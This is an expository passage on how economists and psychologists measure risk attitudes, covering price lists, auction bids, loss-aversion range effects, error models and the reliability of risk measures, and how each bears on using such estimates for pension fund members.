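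In this kind of auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A higher bid makes winning more likely but leaves less profit, so cautious people bid more. If there are n bidders whose values are spread evenly from zero up to some maximum, the model gives

bid = value × (n − 1) / (n − r)

With four bidders, a risk-neutral person bids 75% of their value and a person with r = 0.5 bids 86%.

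Isaac and James's participants had an average r of about 0.5 in the auction, but most of them looked risk seeking when they stated selling prices. Some showed the opposite pattern, looking risk seeking in the auction and risk averse as sellers. Neither the values of r nor the ranking of people stayed the same across the two tasks. No single correction can fix this, because an adjustment that improves the estimates for the majority worsens them for the minority.

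Engel, in *First Price Auctions, Lotteries, And Risk Preferences Across Institutions*, found the reverse in 32 students at Florida State University, who did a Holt–Laury list and then 30 rounds of an auction. The average r was 0.63 in the auction, within the range implied by the list (0.41 to 0.68), and the ranking of students was consistent across the two tasks. The sample is small. The results need not conflict with Isaac and James's, because Engel's students never put a price on a lottery they owned, and that selling task may have caused the disagreement in Isaac and James's data.

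Chapman, Dean and colleagues, in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, asked a representative sample of 3,000 American adults for both a buying price and a selling price for a lottery. The correlation between the two prices was slightly negative, compared with about 0.15 to 0.2 in published experiments with university students. Yet each price was relatively stable over time, and each was closely related to different measures of risk aversion. A fund that repeated the buying question next year might therefore get similar answers and conclude that it had measured risk attitude well, even though the selling question would rank its members quite differently.

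### The pull of the middle row

Some people avoid the ends of a price list. Economists call this the compromise effect, a tendency to prefer options near the middle of whatever set is on offer. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) measured its size with 550 participants in *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*, citing earlier work by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, among others, that had documented it in price lists.

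Each screen showed one lottery and seven alternatives, mostly sure amounts. For a 10% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of $50, the sure amounts ran from $57.00 down to $53.60, which covers r from −1 to 0.99. All participants saw the same top and bottom rows, but the researchers spaced the five rows between them in five different ways. With even spacing, the middle row is about $55.30, slightly more than the lottery's average payoff of $55, so a person who always switches in the middle appears to have an r of about −0.17. When the amounts are crowded towards the lower end, the same person appears risk averse.

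Beauchamp and colleagues first fitted prospect theory without allowing for the habit. They estimated loss aversion at 1.06 when the amounts were crowded near zero and at 1.75 when they were crowded away from it. So the spacing alone made people appear either to weigh gains and losses almost equally or to be clearly loss averse. The estimated curvature of the utility function also changed, by 0.17 between the extreme spacings, and by 0.25 when they used only the questions about losses.

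They then added a term for the position of the row. A participant chooses the alternative in row i over the lottery if

[U(alternative) − U(lottery)] / σ + c_i > ε

where σ scales the difference in utility, ε is a random error and c_i is the pull of the row. The seven values of c_i add up to zero. They turned out to be positive in the top rows, where they favour the sure amount, and negative in the bottom rows, where they favour the lottery, so that people switch closer to the middle. In the outermost rows, the pull was equivalent to 17% to 23% of the lottery's monetary value. For a lottery that someone finds as good as $37, that is $6 to $9.

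With this term in the model, the estimates were nearly the same under all five spacings, though loss aversion still varied slightly with the spacing. For all participants together, r was 0.24 and loss aversion was 1.31.

Researchers can make this correction without varying the spacing if the middle rows of their lists correspond to different values of r. A person with a stable r will then switch in different rows on different lists, while a person drawn to the middle will switch in the same row every time. Controlling for which list each person saw doesn't help, because the pull toward the middle is present in every list.

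The size of the pull toward the middle may be specific to this experiment. Participants answered 64 screens, only the questions about gains could pay out, and the website filled in the remaining rows once a participant marked a switching point, which may have encouraged middle answers. The pull was weaker in the questions that could pay out, but it still distorted their estimates.

Someone who switches halfway down the Holt–Laury list makes five safe choices, close to the average of 5.2 among Holt and Laury's participants at the base payoffs. Some of that measured caution may therefore come from a tendency to switch near the middle. That tendency can't explain the extra caution at higher real payoffs, because the rows were in the same positions.

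Showing the rows one at a time, or in random order, hides the middle of the list. Beauchamp and colleagues suggest that random order might reduce the pull toward the middle but would make the task harder. Engel showed students the ten Holt–Laury rows one at a time and did not let them revise their answers. On average, they switched for good at row 6.86, compared with 6.2 in Holt and Laury's experiment, where all the rows were on one sheet. In an earlier experiment with the one-at-a-time procedure, the average was 7.06. These groups came from different experiments, and the difference between Engel's students and Holt and Laury's was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The average is also sensitive to stray answers, since one late choice of the safe option moves a person's final switch down the list.

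### The range of amounts

The amounts in other questions can also affect the estimate. In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2014) reconsidered a 2007 brain-imaging experiment in which people accepted or rejected coin tosses with gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20. The median estimate of loss aversion was 1.93, and Walasek and Stewart suspected that these ranges had produced it. They were testing a theory called decision by sampling, in which people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have seen. A $10 loss is halfway up the range of losses and a $20 gain is halfway up the range of gains, so under this theory the two feel equally large and the estimate of loss aversion is 2.

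They changed the ranges and fitted an equation to each person's answers. In the equation, the log-odds of accepting depend on the gain, the loss and a general tendency to accept. Loss aversion is the weight on losses divided by the weight on gains. The table gives the medians for three of their four experiments.

| Largest gain and loss | Online, 323 people | Online repeat, 382 people | Laboratory, 82 people, paid |
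|---|---|---|---|
| $40 gain, $20 loss | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| $20 gain, $20 loss | 1.00 | 1.01 | – |
| $40 gain, $40 loss | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| $20 gain, $40 loss | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

In the online experiments, loss aversion disappeared when gains and losses had equal ranges, and the loss-aversion coefficient fell below 1 when losses had the wider range. The evidence for this reversal is weaker, because the 95% confidence interval reached 1.00 in two of three experiments, and the median coefficient was 1.01 in a fourth, with losses of up to $60 and gains of up to $20. Later experiments with the same method reduced loss aversion but did not reproduce the reversal.

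André and De Langhe (2021) objected that Walasek and Stewart had estimated loss aversion from different lotteries in different conditions, which can make the estimates differ even when preferences are identical. Suppose a person weighs gains and losses equally, but value grows with the square root of the amount. Doubling the range then reduces the average value of an extra dollar by a factor of about 1.41. An equation that assumes value is proportional to the amount will therefore estimate loss aversion at about 1.41 when gains have the wider range and about 0.71 when losses do. When André and De Langhe used only the lotteries that appeared in every condition, loss aversion did not differ between conditions.

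Walasek and colleagues (2021), in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, agreed with the criticism of their estimates. But they pointed out that people accepted the lotteries shared by all conditions at very different rates depending on the range, as decision by sampling predicts. They also doubted that the unchanged estimate meant much, since the equation cannot reliably separate loss aversion from a general tendency to reject gambles. The online experiments with $20 and $40 ranges provide little data for separating the two, because only nine of each person's 64 lotteries were shared by all conditions.

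This reply weakens part of the original defence. A reviewer had suggested that people might simply accept about half of the bets they see. Someone who does so will reject an even bet of $16 against $16 when most of the other bets are better, and accept it when most are worse. Walasek and Stewart had answered that their equation would assign this habit to the general tendency to accept, but by 2021 they thought the equation could not separate the two. The acceptance rates therefore don't single out decision by sampling as the explanation. André and De Langhe (2021) made the related point in their answer that testing a theory requires data that only that theory predicts.

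Whichever explanation is right, the range changes how often people accept the same bet, so if one study estimates loss aversion at 1.8 and another at 1.0, the difference may come from the questions rather than the people. The wording of the safe option also matters. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) lists six features of experiments that make people look more loss averse, including presenting the safe option as the status quo and using large numbers for the payoffs.

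### Reading probabilities and learning them

All the lotteries so far came with stated probabilities. Outside the laboratory, people often learn how likely something is from experience. Psychologists imitate this by letting participants draw repeatedly from two unlabelled options before choosing one. The description–experience gap is the finding that people who read the probabilities tend to overweight rare outcomes, as in the fourfold pattern, while people who learn by drawing tend to choose as if they underweighted them.

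Much of the gap can come from small samples. Suppose an option pays $100 with a 10% chance and each participant draws from it seven times. About 48% of participants (0.9^7) will never see the prize, 37% will see it once, and 15% will see it more than once. The person with linear utility from the earlier example values this lottery at $19 after reading the probability, but about half of such people would think it worthless after seven draws, even though their attitude to risk is the same. An experimenter can remove this part of the gap by making everyone's draws match the true frequencies. Any difference that remains must come from how people treat the probabilities, or from other effects such as giving more weight to recent draws.

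A pension fund's questionnaire states the probability of a loss, but members also learn about risk from the markets they have lived through. If a severe fall in share prices has a 5% chance each year, a member who has saved for ten years has about a 60% chance of never having seen one. Members may therefore be more cautious when they answer a question about a stated 5% risk than when they make actual choices.

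### Checking an estimate with a second version

A researcher can find out how much the presentation matters by asking for the same valuation in two versions, with unrelated questions in between. To check the wording, they can offer the 50% chance of $100 once as a gain and once as a possible loss from $100 already in hand. To check the layout, they can use two lists of sure amounts for the same lottery:

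- $20, $30, $40, $50, $60, $70, $80
- $20, $23, $26, $30, $40, $60, $80

Both lists start at $20, end at $80 and have neighbouring rows at $30 and $40. A person whose certainty equivalent is $37 will switch between those rows on either list, which puts r between 0.24 and 0.42. A person who tends to switch near the middle of a list will switch around $50 on one and around $30 on the other, which implies an r of about 0 on the first and about 0.42 on the second. To test whether the range of losses affects choices, a researcher can show some people a few coin tosses among small losses and show others the same tosses among large losses. The researcher should compare how often each group accepts these shared bets before fitting any model. A researcher comparing question formats can keep layout differences from affecting the comparison by using one layout for all of them. *How to reveal people's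 preferences*, for example, presents nine methods as price lists.

If the two answers fall in the same interval, the researcher can combine them. If everyone's answers shift by about the same amount, the ranking of people is still usable, but the level of r depends on the version. Averaging is then a poor solution, because the person with an r of 0.30 for gains and −0.32 for losses would appear almost risk neutral, which describes neither set of choices. It is better to keep the estimate from the version that most resembles the decision at hand. For a pension member who will compare each annual statement with the last one, that is probably the wording with losses.

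If the ranking changes between versions, as it did for Isaac and James, the researcher can't say which member is more cautious. They can still report how the group answered each version, but any r for an individual should come with a range that covers both answers.

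## Separating preference from error

Someone who tosses a coin in every row of the Holt–Laury list will choose the safer option five times on average, and a researcher who counts safe choices would then put their r between 0.15 and 0.41. About 62% of such coin-tossers make five or more safe choices and so look risk averse, compared with about two thirds of Holt and Laury's real participants.

Someone who tossed a coin for each choice would have a 99% chance of going back from B to A at least once, because only 11 of the 1,024 possible ways to fill in the list avoid this. In the first Holt–Laury task, only 13% of people went back, so the participants were not choosing at random. But a researcher can't tell a cautious person from a careless one by counting safe choices, and most people are somewhat cautious and somewhat careless.

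### The same errors on different lists

Five safe choices suggest risk aversion only because a risk-neutral person makes four on this list. If the higher payoff of option B is cut from $3.85 to $2.50 and nothing else changes, a risk-neutral person makes seven. The coin-tosser still makes five, but on the new list that implies an r between −1.15 and −0.68, so they now look strongly risk seeking.

Andersson, Holm and colleagues, in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*, used two lists that differ in this way. Each has ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and every lottery is a coin toss between two payoffs. The first row of their first list offers a choice between a lottery that pays 30 or 50 Danish crowns and one that pays 5 or 60. Further down the list, the 60 rises to 220.

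| List | Safe choices of a risk-neutral person | r implied by five safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| Andersson and colleagues, first list | 2 | 0.44 to 0.53 |
| Holt–Laury | 4 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| Andersson and colleagues, second list | 5 | about 0 |
| Holt–Laury with $2.50 in place of $3.85 | 7 | −1.15 to −0.68 |

Occasional slips have the same effect, but weaker. If a person would make k safe choices without errors, but picks at random in a share e of the rows, they make k + (5 − k)·e on average. A risk-neutral person who picks at random 30% of the time makes 2.9 safe choices on the first Danish list instead of 2, and looks slightly risk averse. Errors pull the count towards five, much as the liking for middle rows does, so a researcher can't tell from the counts which one made answers bunch in the middle.

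This matters most when groups differ in how carefully they answer. Several studies had reported that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk averse. Andersson and colleagues gave their lists to a broad sample of Danish adults, along with a test of abstract reasoning. If low scorers simply make more mistakes, they should look more risk averse than high scorers on the first list and less risk averse on the second. The correlation between test scores and safe choices was −0.07 on the first list and 0.11 on the second. Both correlations are weak but statistically significant, and the sign also flipped among people who took both lists. A real link between ability and risk aversion could not change direction just because the payoffs changed.

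Mechera‑Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, pooled 62 estimates from 30 studies and found no credible association between cognitive ability and risk preference. They add that most tasks classify random answers as risk seeking, whereas the Holt–Laury list classifies them as slightly risk averse.

### How often answers change

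How often a person would choose differently if shown the same two lotteries again depends heavily on the pair. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, analysed the choices of 1,224 Canadian final-year high school students. Each student made 55 choices between two lotteries, with one choice drawn at random for payment. Thirty of the choices came from three lists like Holt and Laury's. The other 25 came from five lists that broke up a menu like Eckel and Grossman's into pairs, so that the payoffs changed from row to row. Almost 90% of the students never switched back and forth on the Holt and Laury lists, but two thirds switched back and forth at least once on the Eckel and Grossman lists.

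Belzil and Jagelka estimate that the median student answered the pairs from the menus at random about 40% of the time, and so picked the worse option about 20% of the time. If that student saw the same pair twice and erred independently each time, the two answers would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). On the Holt–Laury lists, the median student's answers would hardly ever differ.

### Two models of error

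Economists describe errors with a formula for the probability that a person takes the riskier option B. The simplest model has a constant slip rate. The person picks at random with probability e and otherwise takes the option they prefer:

P(B) = (1 − e) + e/2 if r is below r\*

P(B) = e/2 if r is above r\*

where r\* is the value of r at which A and B are equally good. A slip is as likely in an easy row as in a difficult one.

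The more popular model is the logit rule, which makes errors depend on how much is at stake for the person:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ·[EU(B) − EU(A)]))

EU is expected utility, and λ measures how precisely the person chooses. When λ is 0, they choose at random, and when λ is very large, they nearly always take the better option. With λ = 2, a risk-neutral person makes the wrong choice 41% of the time in row 5 of the Holt–Laury list, where B's expected payoff is 18 cents higher, and 5% of the time in row 9, where it is $1.52 higher.

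### Finding the best-fitting r

Either formula lets a researcher estimate r by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters under which the person's actual answers would have been most probable. Take the person who chose A in rows 1 to 4 of the Holt–Laury list, B in row 5, A in row 6 and B from row 7 on. With the slip model, the calculation goes like this:

1. Pick trial values, such as r = 0.55 and e = 0.2. Someone with an r of 0.55 prefers A in rows 1 to 6 and B afterwards, and gives the wrong answer in any row with probability 0.1.
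2. Find the probability of each answer. Nine of the ten match the person's preference and have a probability of 0.9. The B in row 5 has a probability of 0.1.
3. Multiply the ten probabilities. The result, 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.039, is the likelihood of these trial values.
4. Repeat with other values and keep the ones that give the highest likelihood.

An r of 0 also gives 0.039, because only the A in row 6 is then a mistake. With an r of 0.28, the choices in rows 5 and 6 are both mistakes, and the probability falls to 0.0043. So under the slip model, risk neutrality and an r of 0.41 to 0.68 fit equally well, and the observed choices are nine times less likely under the interval that comes from counting safe choices. In practice a computer searches over both e and r, and it adds the logarithms of the probabilities because the product of dozens of them is tiny.

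### Curvature and error can stand in for each other

To estimate r, a researcher must also estimate the error parameter from the same data, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. Suppose a person chooses a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $30 in 40% of trials. Under the logit rule, r = 0.45 with fairly precise choices (λ = 1.13) and r = 0.60 with erratic choices (λ = 0.22) fit this equally well. More trials with the same pair of options won't distinguish between these two explanations.

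A different pair of options can tell the two people apart. Against a sure $45, the first person takes the lottery 2% of the time and the second person 31%. The error parameter determines how quickly choices change as one option improves, so researchers need some pairs close to indifference and some far from it. Pairs with a dominated option, such as $2.00 for certain against $3.85 for certain, are especially useful because no value of r can explain choosing the smaller amount.

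The meaning of λ also depends on r. In the usual utility function, the difference in utility between $50 and $100 is 50 when r = 0, 5.9 when r = 0.5 and 1.6 when r = 0.8. The same λ therefore implies more erratic choices at a high r than at a low one.

### When a higher r predicts more risk taking

Because utility differences shrink in this way, the logit rule can predict that a person with a higher r is more likely to choose the riskier lottery, even though a higher r means more risk aversion. The economist Nathaniel Wilcox pointed this out for a particular kind of lottery, and Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, proved that it affects practically every pair of lotteries. In their example, a person chooses between a sure $5 and a lottery with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. A person with an r of 0.19 finds the two equally good. The logit column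 in the table uses λ = 1. The last column comes from a different model, described below.

| r | Chance of taking the gamble, logit rule | Chance of taking the gamble, random preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 71% |
| 0.32 | 33% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 44% | below 0.1% |

Under the logit rule, the predicted probability of choosing the gamble starts to rise again once r passes 0.75. A person with an r of 5 strongly dislikes the gamble, but the utility function is so flat at that r that the difference in utility between the options is small relative to the errors, so the model predicts that they take the gamble almost half the time. Someone who takes the gamble a third of the time could have an r of 0.32 or an r of 2, and no amount of data on this pair of options would show which.

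The logit rule also fits very cautious people poorly. With λ = 1, it never predicts that someone will choose the gamble less than 22% of the time, so it can't match a person who takes it 5% of the time. Apesteguia and Ballester fitted the logit rule and the random-preference model to the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment, and got r estimates of 0.66 and 0.75 respectively. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. A researcher who uses the logit rule will therefore understate differences in risk aversion among cautious people, where a pension fund most needs to measure them.

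Sung and Wincelberg (2026) prove in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that the problem remains even if each person has their own error parameter, which would let a cautious person have a higher λ. In their example, Anne has an r of 0.8, while Bob has an r of 0.3 and makes noisier choices. Each chooses between a sure amount and a coin toss with the same average. Their errors follow a bell curve, which behaves much like the logit rule.

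| Sure amount against coin toss | Anne takes the sure amount | Bob takes the sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| $8 against $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% |
| $24 against $12 or $36 | 62% | 65% |

Tripling the payoffs multiplies the utility difference by 3^0.2, or 1.25, for Anne and by 3^0.7, or 2.16, for Bob. The errors stay the same size, so Bob's choices become more consistent than Anne's and he looks more cautious. A researcher who had seen only the larger lotteries and used the same model would have to explain why the person who plays safe more often has the lower r.

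Sung and Wincelberg show that some pair of lotteries produces this reversal for any two different values of r, whatever the shape of each person's errors. The reversal persists even if the size of the errors varies smoothly from one pair to another. Because the utility function causes it, they recommend replacing that function, for instance with a mixture of two power functions. The reversal is also connected to the problem of stakes, since a logit model fitted to small lotteries can rank two people in the wrong order on large ones, even if each person has a constant r.

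### Putting the error in the preference

Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to keep the utility function and move the error. In the random-preference model, r itself varies from one choice to the next around the person's average, and the person then chooses correctly given the r of the moment. They take B whenever that momentary r falls below r\*. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ,

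P(B) = Φ((r\* − r) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A higher average r always lowers the chance of the riskier option, as the last column of the table shows for σ = 0.35.

The same answers from one person can give different estimates under different error models. For the person who chose B in row 5 and A in row 6, the slip model fitted best with r near 0 or near 0.55. With σ = 0.35, the random-preference model gives likelihoods of 0.048 for r = 0, 0.094 for r = 0.28 and 0.046 for r = 0.55. The middle value now fits best because two small deviations around a switching point are more probable than one larger deviation. Ten answers are too few to show which error model is right.

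The random-preference model has its own blind spot. It gives a probability of zero to anyone who takes $2.00 over $3.85, since no r can justify that choice, and one such answer would rule out every possible estimate. It also predicts that a person whose r is always positive will never take a coin toss over its average payoff in cash. Researchers usually repair this by adding a slip rate:

P(B) = (1 − e)·Φ((r\* − r) / σ) + e/2

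In this version, σ accounts for wavering near the switching point, and e accounts for answers that make no sense at any nearby r.

### Inattention on harder questions

Belzil and Jagelka fitted this combined model to their 55 choices, changing it only so that the slip rate depends on how hard the task is, how much the two lotteries differ in average payoff, and how many questions the student has already answered. The idea is that people put in effort when it seems worth it. They estimated the parameters separately for each student, with and without slips in the model.

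| Questions | Median r without slips | Median r with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Holt–Laury lists | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Lists made from menus | 0.91 | 0.60 |

On the harder lists, ignoring slips raises the median student's estimated r by about 50%. A typical student should choose the riskier option in most pairs on those lists, so random answers turn more risky choices into safe ones than the reverse. The bias was largest for students who slipped often and preferred the riskier lottery in most pairs.

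Inattention can also look like unstable preferences. Earlier estimates of σ from random-preference models ran from about 0.3 to 0.6, which would mean that a person's attitude to risk shifts a lot from one question to the next. When the model allowed for slips, the median student's σ was 0.01. On this account, most of the apparent change in attitude came from students not paying attention to some of the questions.

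The corrected medians of 0.60 and 0.68 are close, which supports the correction, since the same students should have the same r on both kinds of list. But the model assumes expected utility. The Holt–Laury lists vary the probabilities and the menu lists include sure amounts, and both features can shift choices for reasons unrelated to attention. Some of the 0.31 that the model attributes to slips may come from these features. The model also treats a slip as a 50–50 pick, so a person who takes the safer option whenever they are tired would still look more risk averse than they are.

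In *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018) recommend combining experimental design with statistical modelling. They fitted the random-preference model with slips to the choices of people who had completed both Danish lists. Combining two lists with different neutral points reduced the false link between cognitive ability and risk aversion but did not remove it. The link disappeared only when the model also let the amount of error vary with ability. The same change showed more clearly how risk aversion changes with age, which older people's more frequent errors had partly hidden.

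### Testing the method on invented people

A researcher can use a method called parameter recovery to test whether a set of questions is good enough before giving it to anyone. The researcher simulates the answers of people with a known r and a known error rate, fits the model to those answers, and compares the estimates with the true values. Crosetto and Filippin ran a test of this kind with 100,000 simulated people.

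Suppose a person has an r of 0.28, and so should make five safe choices on a Holt–Laury list, but has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer in each row. Exact calculation under the slip model shows that maximum likelihood picks the correct interval, 0.15 to 0.41, in 64% of cases. The correct interval ties with a wrong one in another 15%, and a wrong one fits better in the remaining 21%. If the chance of a wrong answer rises to 20% per row, the success rate falls to 38%. A single list therefore often misclassifies a moderately careless person, even when the researcher uses the correct model.

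Repeating the list makes the estimate much more accurate. If the person who errs one time in ten fills in the list three times, and the researcher fits all 30 answers together, the best-fitting interval is the correct one in 93% of cases. This assumes that the errors are independent. If the person remembers their first answers and copies them, the 30 answers contain no more information than the first ten.

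Recovery can also expose a poor choice of questions. If the only pair were the 50% chance of $100 against a sure $30, the recovered values of r would scatter widely however many trials the invented people completed, and the researcher would know to add other pairs. Researchers can also generate answers with one error model and fit another. A researcher who had invented inattentive students and fitted a model without slips would have learned in advance that lopsided lists give an r that is too high. Good recovery is a minimum requirement for a design, but it cannot show that real people follow either model.

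### Practice before the real choices

If errors come from unfamiliarity, practice should reduce them. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, tested this with 97 economics students in Bari. Each student made choices in two formats, a menu and a price list, with 24 unpaid practice rounds between the first and last choice in each format. In every practice round, the student rolled a 20-sided die and recorded the result and what they would have won. The experimenters chose the lottery in half of these rounds, and the student chose it in the rest.

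Students' choices did not change systematically in three of the four formats, including both price lists. In the fourth, a five-lottery menu, students moved slightly towards riskier lotteries (p = 0.051). An earlier experiment with a similar procedure also found a move towards risk. The Bari groups were small, with usable data from 39 to 47 students per format, so a modest shift could have gone undetected.

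Students who made mistakes during practice, such as recording the wrong winnings, were more likely to become more risk averse afterwards on the price lists, but not on the menus. They may have learned from the dice that they disliked risk, or they may have become confused and switched to the safer column. Researchers can use the practice records to identify who struggled with the task and let the error rate differ between people, but they can't tell from the records which explanation is right for a particular student. If they treat the final answers as better informed, they are assuming the first explanation.

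## Checking whether the estimate repeats and predicts

An error model can separate a student's mistakes from their preferences, but only for one session and one set of questions. A pension fund will use the estimate years later, for a decision very different from those on a price list. A researcher therefore also needs to check whether the person scores about the same on the same test later, whether a different test gives a similar answer now, and whether the score correlates with what the person does outside the test.

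Much of the evidence compares lottery tasks with a cheaper alternative, which is to ask people how willing they are to take risks.

### The same test later

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, searched for surveys that had asked the same people the same risk questions more than once. They found 358 measures, answered by 579,114 respondents, and sorted the measures into three types. Propensity measures ask people to describe their own willingness to take risks. Frequency measures ask how often people do risky things, such as smoking or gambling. Behavioural measures are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries for real or imaginary money.

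The correlation between two waves of a survey can be low because people answer carelessly or because their attitudes have changed. Bagaïni and colleagues fitted a model that separates these causes. In their model, reliability is the share of the variation between people that is not random error.

| Type of measure | Estimated reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 |
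| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 |

Investment tasks were the most reliable behavioural measures, at 0.33, but even the least reliable propensity questions reached 0.52. Most propensity measures were a single question and most tasks had several parts, so a shortage of questions does not explain the gap. The evidence on tasks is much thinner, though, as they supplied only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations between waves.

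Suppose a fund picks two members at random and guesses that the one with the more cautious score really is more cautious. If scores and errors follow bell curves, the guess will be right 67% of the time when the test has a reliability of 0.25 and 79% of the time when it has a reliability of 0.61, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Careful laboratory studies find higher reliability for tasks. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, in day-long sessions, and retested 109 of the adults six months later. The two sets of scores correlated on average at 0.68 for propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioural tasks. Perez, Hollard and colleagues (2019), in *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in a Popular Risk-Aversion Task?*,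 used the repeated lists in Holt and Laury's data and estimated that the variance of the measurement error is about equal to the variance of the number of safe choices. This puts the list's reliability near 0.5, at which the fund's guess would be right 75% of the time.

Pooling several tasks should give a more stable estimate if their errors are independent, because random slips partly cancel out. Frey and colleagues extracted a common factor from their lottery tasks, but it was not much more stable over six months than the separate tasks. Whatever the lottery tasks have in common may therefore change within half a year.

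### The limit that low reliability puts on agreement

Two tests of exactly the same trait will disagree if both are noisy. Write each person's score as

score = √R · T + √(1 − R) · E

where R is the test's reliability, T is the trait and E is the error, both scaled to have a variance of 1. If the errors on the two tests are unrelated, the scores have only T in common, and their correlation is

√(R₁ · R₂)

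The highest correlation a researcher can expect between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two tests that each have a reliability of 0.25 can be expected to correlate at only 0.25, even if they measure the same thing. If one has a reliability of 0.25 and the other 0.61, the limit is 0.39. A correlation of 0.2 between two lottery tasks with reliabilities this low therefore doesn't show that they measure different traits.

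Bagaïni and colleagues also calculated correlations between different measures taken by the same people. The 65,432 correlations averaged 0.17. The table compares the averages for different kinds of pairs of measures with the highest correlations that the estimated reliabilities allow.

| Pair of measures | Ceiling | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two propensity measures | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.60 | 0.21 |
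| Two behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Propensity measure and behavioural task | 0.39 | about 0.1 or less |
| Frequency measure and behavioural task | 0.39 | about 0.1 or less |

The correlation between two behavioural tasks is 80% of its ceiling, the highest value that noise in the measures allows, so noise could explain most of their disagreement. This estimate is imprecise, and the true correlation could be anywhere from half the ceiling to all of it. The correlation between a task and a self-description is only about a quarter of its ceiling, so noise alone can't explain why they disagree.

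Bagaïni and colleagues consider noise less important. They found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agree. It mattered much more whether the two measures concerned the same area of life, such as health or investment, and whether they were of the same type. But if nearly all the tasks are unreliable, low reliability can lower all their correlations without explaining why some are higher than others.

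Noise explains much less in Frey and colleagues' data, where the behavioural tasks had an average retest correlation of 0.46 but correlated with each other at only 0.08. Those tasks were very different, including a driving test as well as lotteries, while the tasks in the surveys all concerned money.

### Six paid tasks on the same day

In a separate analysis, Pedroni and colleagues compared six of the tasks that the 1,507 people had done for money. People in Berlin received €80 for the day and a starting bonus of €10, which one randomly drawn task could double or wipe out. The researchers classified people as risk averse or risk seeking by comparing their choices with those of someone who always takes the higher average payoff.

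| Task | What people do | Share classified as risk averse |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | Pump up a balloon for a small sum per pump, and lose the money if it bursts | 100% |
| Price lists | Choose between a fixed lottery and others with larger gains and losses | 84% |
| Adaptive lotteries | Choose between pairs that a computer adjusts to earlier answers | 77% |
| Holt–Laury list | Fill in the ten rows, with larger payoffs | 76% |
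| Marbles | Accept or refuse a gamble whose odds appear as black and white marbles | 68% |
| Cards | Turn over winning cards until they stop or hit a losing one | 21% |

Only 13% of people fell on the same side in all six tasks, compared with 9% when the researchers shuffled the results between people at random.

The tasks also ranked people differently, which matters to a fund that only wants to know who is more cautious than whom. Some tasks may make everybody bolder, but that alone would not change the ranking. The rank correlations between tasks ran from 0.06 to 0.34. Several of the lowest involved the balloon task, perhaps because people have to learn its odds as they go. Among the three tasks built from lotteries with stated odds (the price lists, the adaptive lotteries and the Holt–Laury list), the correlations were 0.21 to 0.34.

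Fitting prospect theory did not make the estimates from different tasks agree. The researchers applied it to the price lists, the adaptive lotteries and the card task, in case people had a stable degree of loss aversion or probability weighting that led to different choices in different tasks. The parameters from one task correlated with those from another at 0.12 or less. The median loss aversion coefficient was 1.36 and 1.64 in the two lottery tasks but 0.43 in the card task, where the typical person seemed to care more about gains than losses.

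The team also compared prospect theory with expected utility and with a model in which people ignore the payoffs and choose at random. Prospect theory fitted best for 81% of people on the price lists but for only 36% in the adaptive lotteries, where expected utility fitted best for 51%. In the card task, the random model fitted best for 36%. Only 17% of people had the same best-fitting model in all three tasks, and that model was always prospect theory. Their choices were no more consistent across tasks than anyone else's.

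All these choices were for real money, so the hypothetical format can't be the only reason that lottery estimates are unstable. A developer who responded to Clatterbuck and colleagues' criticism by paying users a few euros for their choices would still get an r that depends on the task. The study doesn't test the faults that hypothetical questions have at high stakes, because a €10 bonus is in the range where Holt and Laury and others found that payment makes little difference.

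### Do people notice?

If people have a single attitude to risk but their choices reveal it inaccurately, they should think they took about the same risk in every task. To test this, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students in Innsbruck four paid tasks in random order: the bomb task, a list of sure amounts, the Holt–Laury list and a menu of six lotteries. After each task, the students rated how risky their decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

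Holzmeister and Stefan measured stability by checking whether the intervals for r from two tasks overlapped. They did not rely on correlations, because even people with a perfectly constant r can produce low correlations when every task sorts them into wide intervals. Four tasks give six pairs, and the average student's intervals overlapped in 2.8 of them, compared with 1.3 for simulated students who chose at random. The real results looked much like those of simulated students whose answer in each task was drawn independently from the answers real students gave in that task, as if a student's choice in one task did little to predict their choice in another.

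The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.22 to 0.37, which is typical. Holzmeister and Stefan reviewed roughly 90 correlations from earlier studies and found values from −0.33, in Isaac and James's data, to 0.86.

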